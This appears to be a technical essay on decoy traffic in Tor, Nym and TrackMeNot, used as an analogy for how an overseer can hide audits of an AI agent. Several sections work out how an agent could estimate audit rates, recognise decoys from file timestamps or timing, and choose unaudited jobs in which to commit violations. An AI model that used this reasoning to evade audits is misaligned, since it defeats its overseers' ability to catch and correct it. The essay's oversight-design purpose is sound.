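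The proof uses a game in which the observer sees every packet on the network but doesn't block or alter any. The observer picks two users, Alice and Bob. One of them sends a message to a receiver the observer controls, and the observer has to guess which one. Its *advantage* is how often it names Alice when she sent the message minus how often it names her when Bob did. Strong anonymity requires this advantage to be negligible, so that the observer can't identify the sender by watching repeatedly.

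A simple attack gives the necessary condition. If the network delivers every message within $\ell$ rounds, then the author must have sent a packet during the $\ell$ rounds before the message arrived. The observer can therefore rule out anyone who sent nothing in that time. Now let $N$ users take turns, so that one of them sends a real message in each round, and let other users send $B$ dummies with it. Over $\ell$ rounds, the users send $\ell(B+1)$ packets. If that is fewer than $N$, some users must have been silent. Strong anonymity therefore requires

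$$\ell\,(B+1) \ge N.$$

A network with 10,000 users that delivers messages within 100 rounds needs at least 99 dummies for every real message. With only nine per real message, at most 1,000 users can send anything in the relevant period, so the observer can rule out Bob about 90% of the time when Alice is the author. The network could instead keep the ratio at nine and take up to 1,000 rounds to deliver messages.

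The condition is similar when users act independently. If each user sends a packet, real or dummy, with probability $p$ in each round, strong anonymity requires $\ell p \ge 1$. Someone who writes once every 100 rounds and wants delivery within ten has to send nine dummies for each real message to reach $p = 0.1$. Das and colleagues proved only that the condition is necessary, and a network that meets it can still give weak protection. At $p = 0.1$, Bob has a 35% chance of sending nothing in a given ten rounds, and the observer can then rule him out.

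The 2018 proof didn't cover networks in which users coordinate their messages. *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2020) extended it to networks where several users each send a *share* of the same message. The receiver needs all the shares to read the message and can't tell which of those users wrote it. If Bob sends a share of Alice's message, the observer can't tell which of them wrote it, even if it controls every relay along the way.

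Coordination removes the need for delay only if every other user sends a share for every real message, which means 9,999 shares per message in a network of 10,000 users. With fewer shares, the condition linking delay and bandwidth still applies, with one extra round allowed. Coordination does relax some of the further requirements that apply when the observer controls some relays. Das and colleagues assume that coordination itself adds no overhead, so real networks would have more overhead than the proof implies.

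The theorem concerns networks, but its method of ruling people out also works on audits. When a review has to finish before an action takes effect, the overseer can't delay the review's trace. This is like a network that has to deliver within one round, where $\ell = 1$ gives $B + 1 \ge N$ and everyone has to send a packet in every round. The equivalent for an overseer is full cover. Silent audits can avoid this requirement because the proof assumes that the observer can see every packet.

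### Learning an audit pattern

An AI agent that wants to know how often the overseer audits a certain kind of job is in much the same position as the observer of a mix. Suppose that the overseer audits a share $a$ of these jobs and delays a share $d$ of the rest as decoys, drawing independently for each job. All of the audited jobs are slow as well, so the share of slow jobs is $s = a + (1-a)d$. If the agent knows $d$, it can subtract the decoys and solve for the audit rate:

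$$a = \frac{s-d}{1-d}.$$

The decoys make this estimate noisier, so with $D$ decoys for every real audit, the agent has to watch $(1+D)/(1-d)$ times as many jobs to reach the same accuracy. When decoys are rare, this is close to $1 + D$, the same factor by which Alice's own dummies protect her. The next table applies the formula to an audit rate of 10%, with 20 jobs of this kind a day and an agent that wants a standard error of two percentage points.

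| Share of unaudited jobs delayed | Decoys per real audit | Jobs the agent has to watch | Time at 20 jobs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 225 | 11 days |
| 10% | 0.9 | 475 | 24 days |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2,475 | 4 months |
| 90% | 8.1 | 20,475 | almost 3 years |
| 100% | 9 | no number is enough | never |

These numbers are calculated from a simple model, not measured from any agent, and they assume that the agent works alone. A hundred copies that shared their notes would need a hundredth of the time, which would cut almost three years to about ten days. Without full cover, decoys only delay an agent from learning a fixed audit rate.

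The agent can subtract the decoys only because it knows how often they occur. If the overseer keeps the decoy rates secret, it can choose them to cancel out the difference in delays between audited and unaudited jobs. In the earlier example, where the overseer audits half of the outside mail and no temporary files, it could delay half of the temporary-file jobs. Both kinds of job would then be slow half of the time, so the agent could not tell which kind was under audit by counting delays. The protection would end if the agent learned the decoy rates, perhaps by testing slow jobs with small violations.

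The overseer can also change the pattern so that old observations stop being useful, but this works only if the overseer replaces each pattern before the agent can learn it. Changing the pattern is easier for an overseer than for the users of a mix, who can't easily change whom they communicate with. *You Cannot Hide for Long* uses real traffic to show that people's communication patterns drift, and describes an attack that follows the drift and still works. In *Do dummies pay off?*, Oya and colleagues suggest that the observer could use a "forgetting factor" that gives less weight to older rounds, which makes the estimate follow recent behaviour more closely but adds noise.

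Decoys can provide the time for this. Suppose the overseer tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to audit 20% of the outside-mail jobs and no temporary-file jobs, or the reverse. Each kind of job then has an average audit risk of 10%, twice the 5% threshold from the running example. Suppose also that the agent notices a delay only after it has committed to a job, so the delay doesn't help it with that job.

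The agent can't learn anything about today's coin toss from yesterday's delays, but it can test for audits by starting the day with ten harmless temporary-file jobs. Without decoys, it will see no delays on about 55% of days. On those days, the chance that the overseer is auditing temporary files falls from 50% to about 10%, so the next temporary-file job has only a 1.9% risk of an audit, which is far too low to deter a violation.

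If the overseer also delays half of all unaudited jobs, temporary-file jobs will be slow 60% of the time on days when the overseer audits them and 50% of the time on other days. Ten jobs are too few for the agent to detect that difference reliably. The chance that the next job will be audited falls below 5% only if two or fewer of the ten were slow, which happens on about 3% of days. The decoy delays have to confuse the agent only until the next coin toss. An agent that did hundreds of these jobs a day could still work out by the afternoon whether they were being audited that day, so the overseer would have to toss the coin more often.

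Changing the daily pattern doesn't hide the long-run average. Pérez-González and colleagues note that when users' habits vary around a steady mean, the least-squares attack still recovers the mean. An agent could likewise learn how often the overseer audits temporary files over a year without knowing which days it audits them. If that average were 2%, below the threshold of 5%, the agent could violate on any day and still expect to gain.

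## Padding and cover traffic measured on Tor and Nym

The formulas for mix networks assume that a dummy looks exactly like a real message. Individual packets on Tor and Nym, two networks that people use to browse the web anonymously, nearly meet this assumption because they are all encrypted and the same size. An eavesdropper can still often work out which site somebody is visiting, because loading a page takes hundreds or thousands of packets and their pattern differs from page to page. Researchers have measured how well different kinds of dummy traffic hide that pattern and how much overhead they add.

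### How a classifier recognises a page

Tor sends a user's traffic through three relays, so no single relay knows both who the user is and which site they are visiting. It doesn't hold packets back to shuffle them, as a mix does. Anyone watching the link between the user and the first relay, such as an internet provider or the owner of a Wi-Fi hotspot, therefore sees packets with close to their original timing.

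*Website fingerprinting* exploits this. The attacker picks a list of sites, loads each one many times over Tor, and records each packet's time and direction. The attacker then trains a classifier on these labelled recordings and applies it to the victim's traffic. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups the useful clues into timing, length, order, bursts, direction and coarse totals such as bandwidth. Tik-Tok, a widely used classifier, uses only one number per packet, its time multiplied by +1 if incoming or −1 if outgoing.

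Most tests assume a *closed world*, in which the victim visits only sites on the attacker's list. This makes the attack easier than in practice, and researchers still dispute how serious the real threat is, as Pulls, Korhonen and colleagues (2026) note in *Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses*. The tests are better suited to comparing defences than to measuring that threat.

Some studies report accuracy, the share of visits that the classifier labels correctly. Others report the *F1 score*, which combines two measures. *Precision*, $P$, is the share of the classifier's guesses of a given site that are right, and *recall*, $R$, is the share of visits to that site that it recognises. F1 is their harmonic mean:

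$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A perfect classifier scores 1. A classifier with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 0.64, below the ordinary average of 0.70, because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower value.

Recall is the same as the hit rate for audits, but F1 also depends on how common the target is, so an F1 score from these studies can't be used directly in the deterrence condition. An agent with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would have an F1 score of 0.92 if the overseer audited half of all jobs and 0.77 if it audited a tenth, although the agent would be equally good at recognising audits in both cases.

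### Filling gaps or keeping to a schedule

*Adaptive padding* adds dummy packets where a pause would otherwise stand out. WTF-PAD, the best-known version, does this without delaying real packets. It uses recorded traffic to estimate how long the pauses between bursts usually last and how closely packets follow one another within a burst. While a page loads, the software draws a random waiting time from the typical pauses. If real data arrives before the time runs out, it draws again. If not, it starts a fake burst, sending dummies at the intervals of a real one until the burst ends or real data arrives.

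FRONT, a related scheme, sends a random number of dummy packets at random times during each page load, mostly near the start, whether or not there are gaps in the traffic. Two visits to the same page therefore look different.

*Regularization* makes real packets wait for a schedule. In Tamaraw, the standard example, packets leave at a constant rate in each direction. *Lightening the Load* (Khajavi and Wang, 2025) uses a setting with one packet up every 40 milliseconds and one down every 12. Each real packet takes the next free slot, and dummies fill the empty slots. Once the page has loaded, dummies continue in each direction until the number of packets reaches a multiple of a number $L$. With $L = 100$, pages that need 730 and 770 downward slots both end at 800. If their upward counts also match, an eavesdropper sees the same traffic for both.

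Only the final counts differ between visits, so the best possible guess is the most common site among visits with the same counts. If 40 visits end at the same counts and ten of them are to the most common site, that guess is right 25% of the time. Averaging this accuracy over all visits gives an upper limit for any classifier, including future ones.

### How the two families have held up

Adaptive padding has become less effective as classifiers have improved. WTF-PAD worked against the classifiers of its time, which relied on hand-chosen features. In 2018 a neural network called Deep Fingerprinting, which uses only packet direction, identified over 90% of visits despite WTF-PAD. Khajavi and Wang list the strongest published attack on each defence. By 2025 these attacks identified 96.6% of visits protected by WTF-PAD, 95.9% by FRONT and 25.3% by Tamaraw.

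Those results come from separate studies. Pulls and colleagues compared several defences more directly by simulating them on the same recordings of 95 sites and running five classifiers against each defence. Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time. RegulaTor, in the table below, mainly regularizes surges in traffic.

| Defence | Accuracy of weakest classifier | Accuracy of strongest classifier | Extra bandwidth | Extra delay |
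|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| FRONT | 59% | 91% | 73% | 0% |
| Ephemeral, dummies only | 40% | 75% | 59% | 0% |
| RegulaTor | 34% | 66% | 90% | 8% |
| Tamaraw | 25% | 33% | 129% | 73% |
| Ephemeral, dummies and delays | 10% | 26% | 98% | 68% |

FRONT's protection depends heavily on which classifier the attacker uses. Testing it only against Deep Fingerprinting, the oldest of the five classifiers, would make it look far better than it is. Tamaraw's results hardly change from one classifier to the next.

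Pulls and colleagues developed the *ephemeral* defences. Their software generates random padding programs, keeps those whose simulated overhead falls within set limits, and gives every connection a different one, so that an attacker can't train on the exact defence the victim is using. The version that also delays real packets beat Tamaraw in this test with less overhead, even though its programs react to real traffic. This shows that a defence can hide a pattern well without a fixed schedule. But the ephemeral defences have no proven limit on an attacker's success, and Khajavi and Wang note that later attacks have defeated almost all defences without one.

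Padding can slow a connection even when the defence never deliberately delays a packet, because dummy packets take up limited capacity that real data needs. When Pulls and colleagues added a bottleneck to the simulation, a lighter version of FRONT with only 18% extra bandwidth more than doubled the loading time.

The attacker doesn't need much computing power either. In *Local Order Matters*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on an ordinary processor, using packet directions without timing. It identified 94.1% of visits to 95 sites without a defence and 54.2% with FRONT. When they shuffled the packets within each FRONT recording, which kept the totals but destroyed the order, and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 7.6%. The network had therefore relied mostly on packet order, which FRONT had not hidden. Its accuracy also rose from 28% using the first 1,000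 packets of a visit to 55% using the first 5,000.

Khajavi and Wang designed *Adaptive Tamaraw* to reduce the overhead of the provable approach. It starts every page load on a common schedule, predicts from the traffic so far which group of similar patterns the load belongs to, and switches to a lower-overhead schedule chosen for that group. Each group contains at least $k$ patterns, and every load that joins it switches at the same point, so the time of the switch doesn't distinguish between members of the group.

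On one data set, with $k = 2$ and $L = 1{,}000$, Adaptive Tamaraw cut the average bandwidth overhead from 258% to 223% and the time overhead from 199% to 135%. But such small groups give weak protection. The proven limit on the attacker's accuracy was about 75% with $k = 2$ and $L = 100$, and below 17% with $k = 30$ and $L = 1{,}000$. The safer setting still had a bandwidth overhead of 248% and a time overhead of 150%. For sites that were not in the training data, Adaptive Tamaraw needed only 2 to 5 percentage points less bandwidth than the original Tamaraw for the same limit on delay.

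### What people actually use

Tor has deployed neither WTF-PAD nor Tamaraw for page loads. According to the Tor Project's *Circuit-level padding*, Tor uses a system derived from WTF-PAD to hide that a user is connecting to an *onion service*, a site reachable only inside Tor. Setting up such a connection produces an unusual sequence of packets, so Tor adds dummies to make the first ten packets match those of ordinary browsing. This takes about 11 dummies for one type of connection and four for another. The padding doesn't disguise the packets' timing.

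Kadianakis and Perry (2019) proposed this scheme in *Hiding onion service clients using padding*. Pulls and colleagues report that attackers can still recognise the connections. Tor's newer client software, Arti, gained experimental support for this type of padding in October 2025 (wesleyac, 2025, *Arti 1.6.0 released*).

Tor also sends a dummy whenever the link between a user and the first relay has been quiet for a random period between 1.5 and 9.5 seconds. The Tor Project's *Connection-level padding* explains that this is meant to limit what can be learned from the traffic logs that many internet routers keep. A router typically starts a new log entry after a connection has been silent for a set time, and no common router appears to use a time shorter than ten seconds. If the connection never goes quiet for that long, the log shows only a total for each half-hour or so. The padding uses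 about 100 bytes per second on an otherwise idle connection.

This padding needs little extra traffic because the observer's measurements are coarse, and it would do nothing against someone recording every packet. Coarse timestamps would limit an AI agent in the same way. If the agent's only clock showed whole seconds, the 6.8-millisecond delay from Zhu and colleagues' monitor would push a reply into the next second about 0.7% of the time, so the agent could learn almost nothing from a single reply.

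Mullvad VPN, a commercial service that sends its customers' traffic through an encrypted tunnel, has offered the ephemeral defences as an option for a year. Pulls and colleagues say that thousands of people use them daily.

### Nym's cover traffic under test

Nym is a mix network designed for messages that also carries web traffic. Each packet takes its own route through three mixes, and each mix delays it by a random time that averages 50 milliseconds. By default, the user's software sends a packet every 20 milliseconds on average, using a dummy if no real packet is waiting. The timing follows a *Poisson process*, in which the time since the last packet doesn't help predict when the next one will leave. A separate stream adds another dummy about every 200 milliseconds. All dummies travel in loops through the network and return to the user.

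*Website fingerprinting on Nym*, by Jollès, Wicky and colleagues, reports the first measurements of website fingerprinting on the network and shows that Nym's claim about its cover traffic doesn't hold for web browsing. Nym's *Cover Traffic* claims that the stream looks the same to an observer whether or not a user is communicating, and that the scheme prevents analysis of both volume and timing.

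An automated Firefox browser loaded ten pages from each of 79 popular websites 20 times, which produced 15,800 recordings. It did this over Tor, the live Nym network, and a private Nym test network of six mixes in Germany and Britain. The eavesdropper watched the link between the user and the gateway, Nym's entry point. Tik-Tok was trained on 60% of the recordings and tested on identifying the site in the rest. Both overheads in the table are relative to loading the same page directly, so an extra bandwidth of 3.73× means that a page used 4.73 times as much data in total.

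| Network | F1 score | Extra bandwidth | Extra loading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor | 0.94 | 0.64× | 2.80× |
| Nym test network, default settings | 0.87 | 3.73× | 3.69× |
| Nym live network, default settings | 0.69 | 8.97× | 11.93× |

The live network's better score probably has little to do with its design. About 5% of packets had to be resent, and packets took widely varying routes around the world, so many arrived out of order. Jollès and colleagues suggest that this disorder confused the classifier. It also made pages take about 13 times as long to load as they would over a direct connection. The user's software kept sending dummy packets while pages loaded, which helps to explain the ninefold bandwidth overhead.

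The test network had the opposite bias, because its short, stable routes helped the attacker. To allow for this, the researchers also ran Tor on the same machines. On a reduced list of 58 sites, Tik-Tok scored 0.96 against Tor and 0.87 against Nym, so Nym's delays and dummies together lowered the score only modestly.

In an *open-world* test, the classifier only has to detect whether a visit is to one of the listed sites. It first scored 0.92 for Tor and 0.87 for the Nym test network. Jollès and colleagues then noticed that the listed sites loaded faster than the others, so the classifier could partly rely on loading time. With a new selection that matched the loading times, the scores fell to 0.77 and 0.61. A test of decoy audits could have the same flaw. If the real audits fell on longer jobs than the decoys did, an agent might seem to recognise audits when it was only recognising long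 jobs.

### Why the default settings failed

The researchers changed one part of the test network at a time and repeated the attack on the 58 sites. The table also includes their two new defences, WTF4Nym and POISS-OFF.

| Setting | F1 score | Extra bandwidth | Extra loading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.87 | 3.54× | 3.78× |
| User's software sends twice as often | 0.84 | 5.54× | 3.74× |
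| No cover traffic | 0.97 | 1.13× | 3.13× |
| No cover traffic, no mix delay | 0.91 | 1.16× | 0.88× |
| No cover traffic, twice the mix delay | 0.98 | 1.31× | 5.64× |
| Default, plus Poisson sending by the requester | 0.64 | 7.90× | 12.66× |
| WTF4Nym | 0.39 | 4.22× | 3.78× |
| POISS-OFF | 0.06 | 8.06× | 7.32× |

Cover traffic had some effect, since removing it raised the score from 0.87 to 0.97. It mixed requests leaving the user's computer into a steady stream of dummies, but it did not hide the web page coming back. The page returned through a program called the *network requester*, which fetches pages on the user's behalf and by default forwards the data as soon as it arrives. This produced large bursts that stood out against the low background of the user's own returning dummies. In one recording, the median incoming traffic was 6 kilobytes per 50 milliseconds, while the bursts rose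 above 23.

To find which direction of traffic revealed the site, Jollès and colleagues trained a simpler classifier on counts and times for one direction at a time. It named the right site 72% of the time from incoming traffic and 44% of the time from outgoing traffic. With both, it was right 70% of the time, so the outgoing traffic added nothing to what the incoming traffic revealed. This is why sending outgoing packets twice as often barely helped, though it raised the bandwidth overhead by more than half.

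Making the network requester send at Poisson intervals of 20 milliseconds also worked less well than hoped. It slowed the page down and smoothed out the bursts, but the requester's dummy packets looped back to it without crossing the link that the eavesdropper was watching, so they didn't fill the gaps in the page's data on that link.

Mix delays, which make it harder to match a message's sender with its receiver, helped the attacker recognise web pages. Without cover traffic, the F1 score was 0.91 with no mix delay, 0.97 with the default average of 50 milliseconds per mix, and 0.98 with an average of 100 milliseconds. Jollès and colleagues give two reasons. Longer delays make ordinary fluctuations in the network matter less, so two visits to the same page look more alike. They also separate each request from its response, which keeps the packets in the same order across visits. When the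 two overlap, their packets interleave differently each time. With cover traffic running, the effect of the delays mostly disappeared.

### Two repairs

WTF4Nym adapts WTF-PAD to Nym by having the gateway send fake bursts to the user without delaying real data. The user's software turns this padding on with a message disguised as an ordinary dummy. The gateway waits a random time, then draws the burst's height and duration from distributions learned from real page loads. If a real burst arrives in the meantime, the gateway stops and schedules another fake one for later.

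An early version of WTF4Nym produced bursts much larger than real ones, which the Tik-Tok attack could easily distinguish. After the researchers had it learn separate packet intervals for bursts of different heights, the attack's F1 score fell to 0.39. Doubling the rate of outgoing packets had used more bandwidth and left the score at 0.84. WTF4Nym adds its dummy packets to incoming traffic, where the eavesdropper was getting most of the information.

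POISS-OFF extends the Poisson schedule to both ends of the connection. The requester sends the user a packet every ten milliseconds on average, using dummies to fill empty slots, and continues until the total time reaches a multiple of seven seconds. Both ends stop sending dummies when the user isn't browsing. The attacker's F1 score fell to 0.06, while random guessing among 58 sites would be right about 2% of the time. An earlier attempt to have the requester send packets regularly had left the score at 0.64. POISS-OFF used almost the same bandwidth as that attempt, and pages loaded faster. Compared with Nym's default, a page needs about twice the data and takes about 1.7 times as long to load.

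These results come from simulating the defences on recorded traffic. The researchers also built a working prototype of WTF4Nym. It scored 0.37 but needed more bandwidth (5.52× instead of 4.22×) because their script couldn't time packets precisely enough. Nym planned to introduce both defences in the first half of 2026.

A stronger attacker might score higher than 0.06 against POISS-OFF. When Jollès and colleagues simulated Tamaraw on Tor, Tik-Tok also scored 0.06, but the strongest classifier that Pulls and colleagues used identified 33% of visits under their own version of Tamaraw. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the settings and measures differ.

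### Covering the traces of an audit

Nobody has run these experiments on audits of an AI agent, so what follows is by analogy. An audit can leave more than one kind of trace. Suppose the checking model in the running example opens the same files as the agent. An audit then delays the reply and also changes each file's last-opened time. If the overseer adds only decoy delays, an agent that looks at the file times will still recognise every audited job, however many decoys there are, just as a classifier on Nym could ignore the outgoing packets. Other traces might include a usage quota that runs down faster or replies that come back in an unusual order.

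Each decoy also has to leave the same combination of traces as a real audit. If real audits produce both a late reply and a new file timestamp, while each decoy produces only one of the two, the agent can identify the audits by looking for jobs with both. Removing a trace is usually easier than imitating it, for example by letting the checking model work on a copy of the files. Dummy reviews that keep a distant server busy are useless if the agent can't observe that server, as were the dummies that looped back to Nym's requester.

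An agent can detect a small difference between audited and unaudited jobs by combining evidence from many replies. Suppose decoys make 50% of replies slow in an unaudited job, while 60% are slow in an audited one. A single reply is very weak evidence, but over 200 harmless actions the agent will see about 120 slow replies if the job is under audit and about 100 if it isn't. If it treats any count above 110 as a sign of an audit, it will detect about 91% of audited jobs and wrongly flag about 7% of unaudited ones. At an audit rate of 10%, a job that looks safe then has only a 1% chance of being under audit, far below the 5% threshold. Website classifiers also work by combining weak evidence, in their case from thousands of packets.

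Full cover on a fixed schedule gives an agent no timing information to accumulate. If every reply came back exactly two seconds after the request, and the checks always finished in time, even a very capable agent could learn nothing about audits from the delay. Decoys that imitate real audits offer no such assurance. Testing them on one agent shows only how well that agent recognises them, and a more capable agent may recognise them more often. WTF-PAD also did well in tests until better classifiers were developed.

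If a reply takes more than two seconds, the agent knows that the action was audited. If 2% of checks take that long, a job with ten audited actions has an 18% chance of at least one late reply. An 18% chance of certain exposure would alarm someone relying on Tor. The overseer can tolerate it because a job with no late replies still has an 8.3% chance of being under audit, so a violation in such a job is still not worthwhile for the agent.

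## Fake search queries and the problem of believable decoys

Dummy packets on a Tor or Nym connection only have to match real ones in size, timing and direction, because nobody watching the connection can read them. But a search engine can read every query it receives, so a program that hides someone's searches among fakes has to invent queries that this particular person might have typed.

TrackMeNot, a free browser extension, has tried to hide users' searches among fake ones since August 2006. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How to Obfuscate*, Helen Nissenbaum, Daniel Howe and Vincent Toubiana developed it in response to a US Department of Justice request for Google's search logs. Also in 2006, AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users under pseudonyms, and at least one of them could be identified from her searches alone. Nissenbaum told IAPP (2009), an association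 of privacy professionals, that obfuscation seemed a "good technique for a weak party to use when engaged with a powerful party".

### Where the fake queries come from

The first version was crude. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in 2006 that it sent a query every twelve seconds, about 2,400 in a working day, and that some of its phrases were more embarrassing than anything they might hide. He thought a computer could easily filter out the fake queries.

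Later versions of the extension try harder to imitate a person. Sai Teja Peddinti and Nitesh Saxena read its code for *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation* (2010). The extension starts with a list of phrases from news feeds and popular searches, picks one at random, and sometimes cuts it to its longest word or puts it in quotation marks. After sending the query, it replaces a random entry in the list with a new keyword from the results page. It also updates the list using the results of the user's own searches, so the list should drift towards their interests.

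The user sets how often the extension sends fake queries, and the extension adds a random offset to each interval. In "burst mode" it sends several related queries in quick succession, as people do when they refine a search. It copies the technical details that the user's browser sends with each request. It also sometimes clicks on a search result, but avoids advertisements.

Howe and Nissenbaum (2008) describe these features as an attempt to mimic how people search, and report more than 350,000 downloads. According to the TrackMeNot website, the extension's "ghost" queries make it significantly harder to build an accurate profile of a user. The extension can't hide a name or phone number that someone types into a search, and its developers recommend Tor for hiding the user's network address.

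### A test with AOL's logs

Peddinti and Saxena tested the extension on 60 people from the AOL logs, which cover three months. For each person, they replayed the third month's searches in a browser running TrackMeNot, which sent Google fake searches alongside the real ones. They assumed that the search engine already held each person's searches from the first two months. A search engine can also run TrackMeNot itself to see what the fakes look like, so they ran a separate copy for a week and collected 42,334 fake queries. They trained standard classifiers on these fakes and the real searches from the first two months, using only the words in each query.

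On average, the classifiers recognised 48.88% of the real queries and mistook 0.02% of the fakes for real ones. They identified every real query from some people and less than 10% from others. The 48.88% figure somewhat overstates the attack's success because it uses whichever classifier did best on each group of users, which a search engine would not know in advance. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that Peddinti and Saxena report separately, mistook 57% of the fakes for real queries in one group and 87% in another.

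Peddinti and Saxena conclude that a query classified as real almost certainly is real, but this depends on the number of fakes. If someone makes 100 searches in a month while the extension sends one fake a minute, the real queries are mixed with about 43,000 fakes. At the average error rates, the search engine would pick out 49 real queries and nine fakes, so about 85% of its picks would be right. With ten fakes a minute and the same error rates, it would pick out 49 real queries and 86 fakes, so only 36% would be right. They found that sending fakes more often did not reduce the share of real queries that their best classifier recognised. It would still have made the resulting profile less reliable.

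Their results are weaker evidence about timing than they appear. When they gave the classifiers each query's time as well as its words, accuracy stayed the same or fell. But they supplied the time as a full calendar date, which never recurs, so the classifiers had no direct way to learn that someone usually searches in the evening. They also found that people who searched only at weekends were almost completely exposed. Their explanation was that any weekday query must be fake, but that can't be the reason, because the classifiers in the main test did not see the dates.

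In a smaller check, Peddinti and Saxena trained the classifiers on one person's search history and applied them to three other people. The classifiers recognised none of the real queries, so the attack needed examples of the target's own real searches as well as examples of fakes. This is the most useful result for audits, because an AI agent trying to tell real audits from decoys also needs labelled examples, and a careful overseer can make those hard to get.

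If an agent had the same average error rates against an overseer auditing 10% of jobs, a job it did not recognise as audited would still have a 5.4% chance of being audited, just above the 5% threshold from the running example. If the agent recognised 80% of audits, as the classifiers did with the queries of the most exposed users, the chance would fall to 2.2%.

### The developers' replies

Toubiana and colleagues responded with a redesign in *TrackMeNot* (2011). Their formal goal, *query indistinguishability*, requires that a classifier be equally likely to label real and fake queries as fake. In audit terms, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate must be equal. The new version records how a person's searches are spread over topics and the hours of the week, imitates both patterns, and sends fakes only while the browser is active.

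Toubiana and colleagues showed that a general tool for detecting automated searches did not flag the new version of TrackMeNot. Yahoo! let users see the interest profiles it had built, and they found that these included the fake queries' topics. Balsa (2019), in *Chaff-based profile obfuscation*, objects that neither result shows that the fakes are indistinguishable from real queries, because neither the tool nor Yahoo! was trying to detect TrackMeNot. A search engine could train a classifier on the extension's output, as Peddinti and Saxena had done.

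Balsa also found a flaw in how the redesign hides a person's interests. The redesign pairs a topic the person searches for with one they never search for, and sends fake queries about the second equally often. An observer who notices two topics with the same frequency can infer that one is fake, and has a 50% chance of guessing which, however many fake queries are sent.

Other tests also found weaknesses. In *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan (2012) grouped queries by meaning and separated some real ones from fakes without labelled examples, although they had only three users. *Evaluation of a Query-Obfuscation Mechanism for the Privacy Protection of User Profiles*, by Estrada-Jiménez, Rodríguez and colleagues, found that the extension helped against attempts to identify a user but not enough against attempts to classify one. In *It wasn't me! Plausible Deniability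 in Web Search*, Mac Aonghusa and Leith (2016) studied what a search engine's personalisation reveals about what it has learned. They detected threats to users' deniability on every topic they tested, even after adding noise queries and misleading clicks.

The developers also reply that they never promised strong privacy. Houssiau and colleagues (2023), in *Web Privacy*, report that some makers of such tools say they aim to protest mass data collection, and TrackMeNot's developers likewise describe the extension on their website as a way to amplify users' discontent. This is a reasonable defence of a protest tool, but an overseer can't use it, because decoys don't deter an agent that can recognise them.

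### Why content is harder to fake than timing

Balsa, Troncoso and Diaz (2012) analysed six tools of this kind in *OB-PWS* and found vulnerabilities in their designs. Balsa's later thesis explains several of these in detail. One of the tools, Plausibly Deniable Search, removes timing clues by sending each real query and its fakes at the same moment. It also replaces the real query with a similar one from a prepared list so that the wording doesn't reveal which query is real, though the subject of the queries still can.

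Balsa gives the example of someone who searches for Justin Bieber, Toy Story and Disneyland. The tool files these under music, cartoons and amusement parks, and pairs each with a fake query, about history, physics and cars. Each pair looks balanced, but an observer with a category for children's entertainment will notice that three of the six queries belong to it and the other three have nothing in common.

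A program can copy the timing of real searches by measuring it, but to copy their content, it would have to reproduce every connection an observer might look for between them, including connections its designers never thought of. The classifiers of 2010 only checked which words appeared in a query, whereas a modern language model can also assess whether one search follows naturally from another.

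Another tool is designed to make each person's profile look like the average user's. In Balsa's worked example, one topic accounts for 20% of a person's searches but only 10% of the average user's. The tool therefore sends no fake queries on that topic and adds them on others until the topic's share falls to 10%. That share looks ordinary, but every query on the topic is real, so an observer who knows how the tool works can pick those queries out.

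An overseer that evens out delays can make the same mistake. In an earlier example, the overseer audited half of all outside mail and no temporary-file jobs, and could hide this pattern by delaying half of the temporary-file jobs. An agent that worked out the rule would know that every slow mail job was a real audit and every slow file job was a decoy. It could then use these jobs as labelled examples to learn any small difference between real audits and decoys.

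### Decoys that follow risk

Real audits usually follow risk, just as real searches follow a person's interests. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs over ten days, and 100 of them send mail to outside addresses. The overseer can audit 100 jobs. It audits 50 of the mail jobs because they are riskier, and 50 of the 900 routine jobs.

If the overseer spreads 100 decoy delays evenly over the 900 unaudited jobs, about six fall on mail jobs and 94 on routine ones. A slow mail job is 90% likely to have been audited, and a slow routine job only 35% likely. The agent can therefore use the type of job to help judge whether a delay was a real audit.

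The overseer could instead use its risk rule to pick 200 jobs, twice as many as it can review, and toss a coin to decide whether each gets a real audit or a decoy. The rule would pick all 100 mail jobs and 100 of the routine ones.

| | Decoys spread evenly | Pick by risk, then toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Slow mail jobs | 56 | 100 |
| Chance that a slow mail job is a real audit | 90% | 50% |
| Slow routine jobs | 144 | 100 |
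| Chance that a slow routine job is a real audit | 35% | 50% |
| Mail jobs that are visibly unaudited | 44 | 0 |
| Routine jobs that are visibly unaudited | 756 | 800 |

These numbers are expected values. With the coin toss, the type of job no longer helps the agent tell a real audit from a decoy. More importantly, the decoys now cover the jobs where a violation would do the most harm. Under the even spread, the agent could safely commit violations in 44 mail jobs once it saw that they were fast. The 800 fast routine jobs still need silent audits.

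The coin toss does not hide the overseer's focus on mail, since all mail jobs are slow and only a ninth of the others are. This does little harm here, because even the routine jobs have a 5.6% audit rate, above the 5% threshold.

Balsa notes that fake searches on sensitive subjects such as bombs or HIV could get a user into trouble, but if the fake searches leave those subjects out, any search about them must be real. Similarly, an overseer may not want to slow down urgent work with decoys. But if it delays urgent jobs only when it audits them, every delay in an urgent job reveals an audit.

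### How small differences add up

Even when a decoy is placed on a plausible job, an agent may be able to detect it if it looks slightly different from a real audit. Suppose the overseer delays every job, but replies take 50 milliseconds longer on average under a real audit than under a decoy. Suppose also that the delays in both cases are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, and that the agent knows both averages.

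If real audits and decoys are equally common, the agent's best guess is "audit" whenever the delay is above the midpoint between the two averages. With $n$ replies that all belong to the same type, it compares their average delay with that midpoint, and is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\times 50}{2\times 200}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a single reply this is $\Phi(0.125)$, or 55%, hardly better than a coin toss. For 100 replies it is $\Phi(1.25)$, or 89%.

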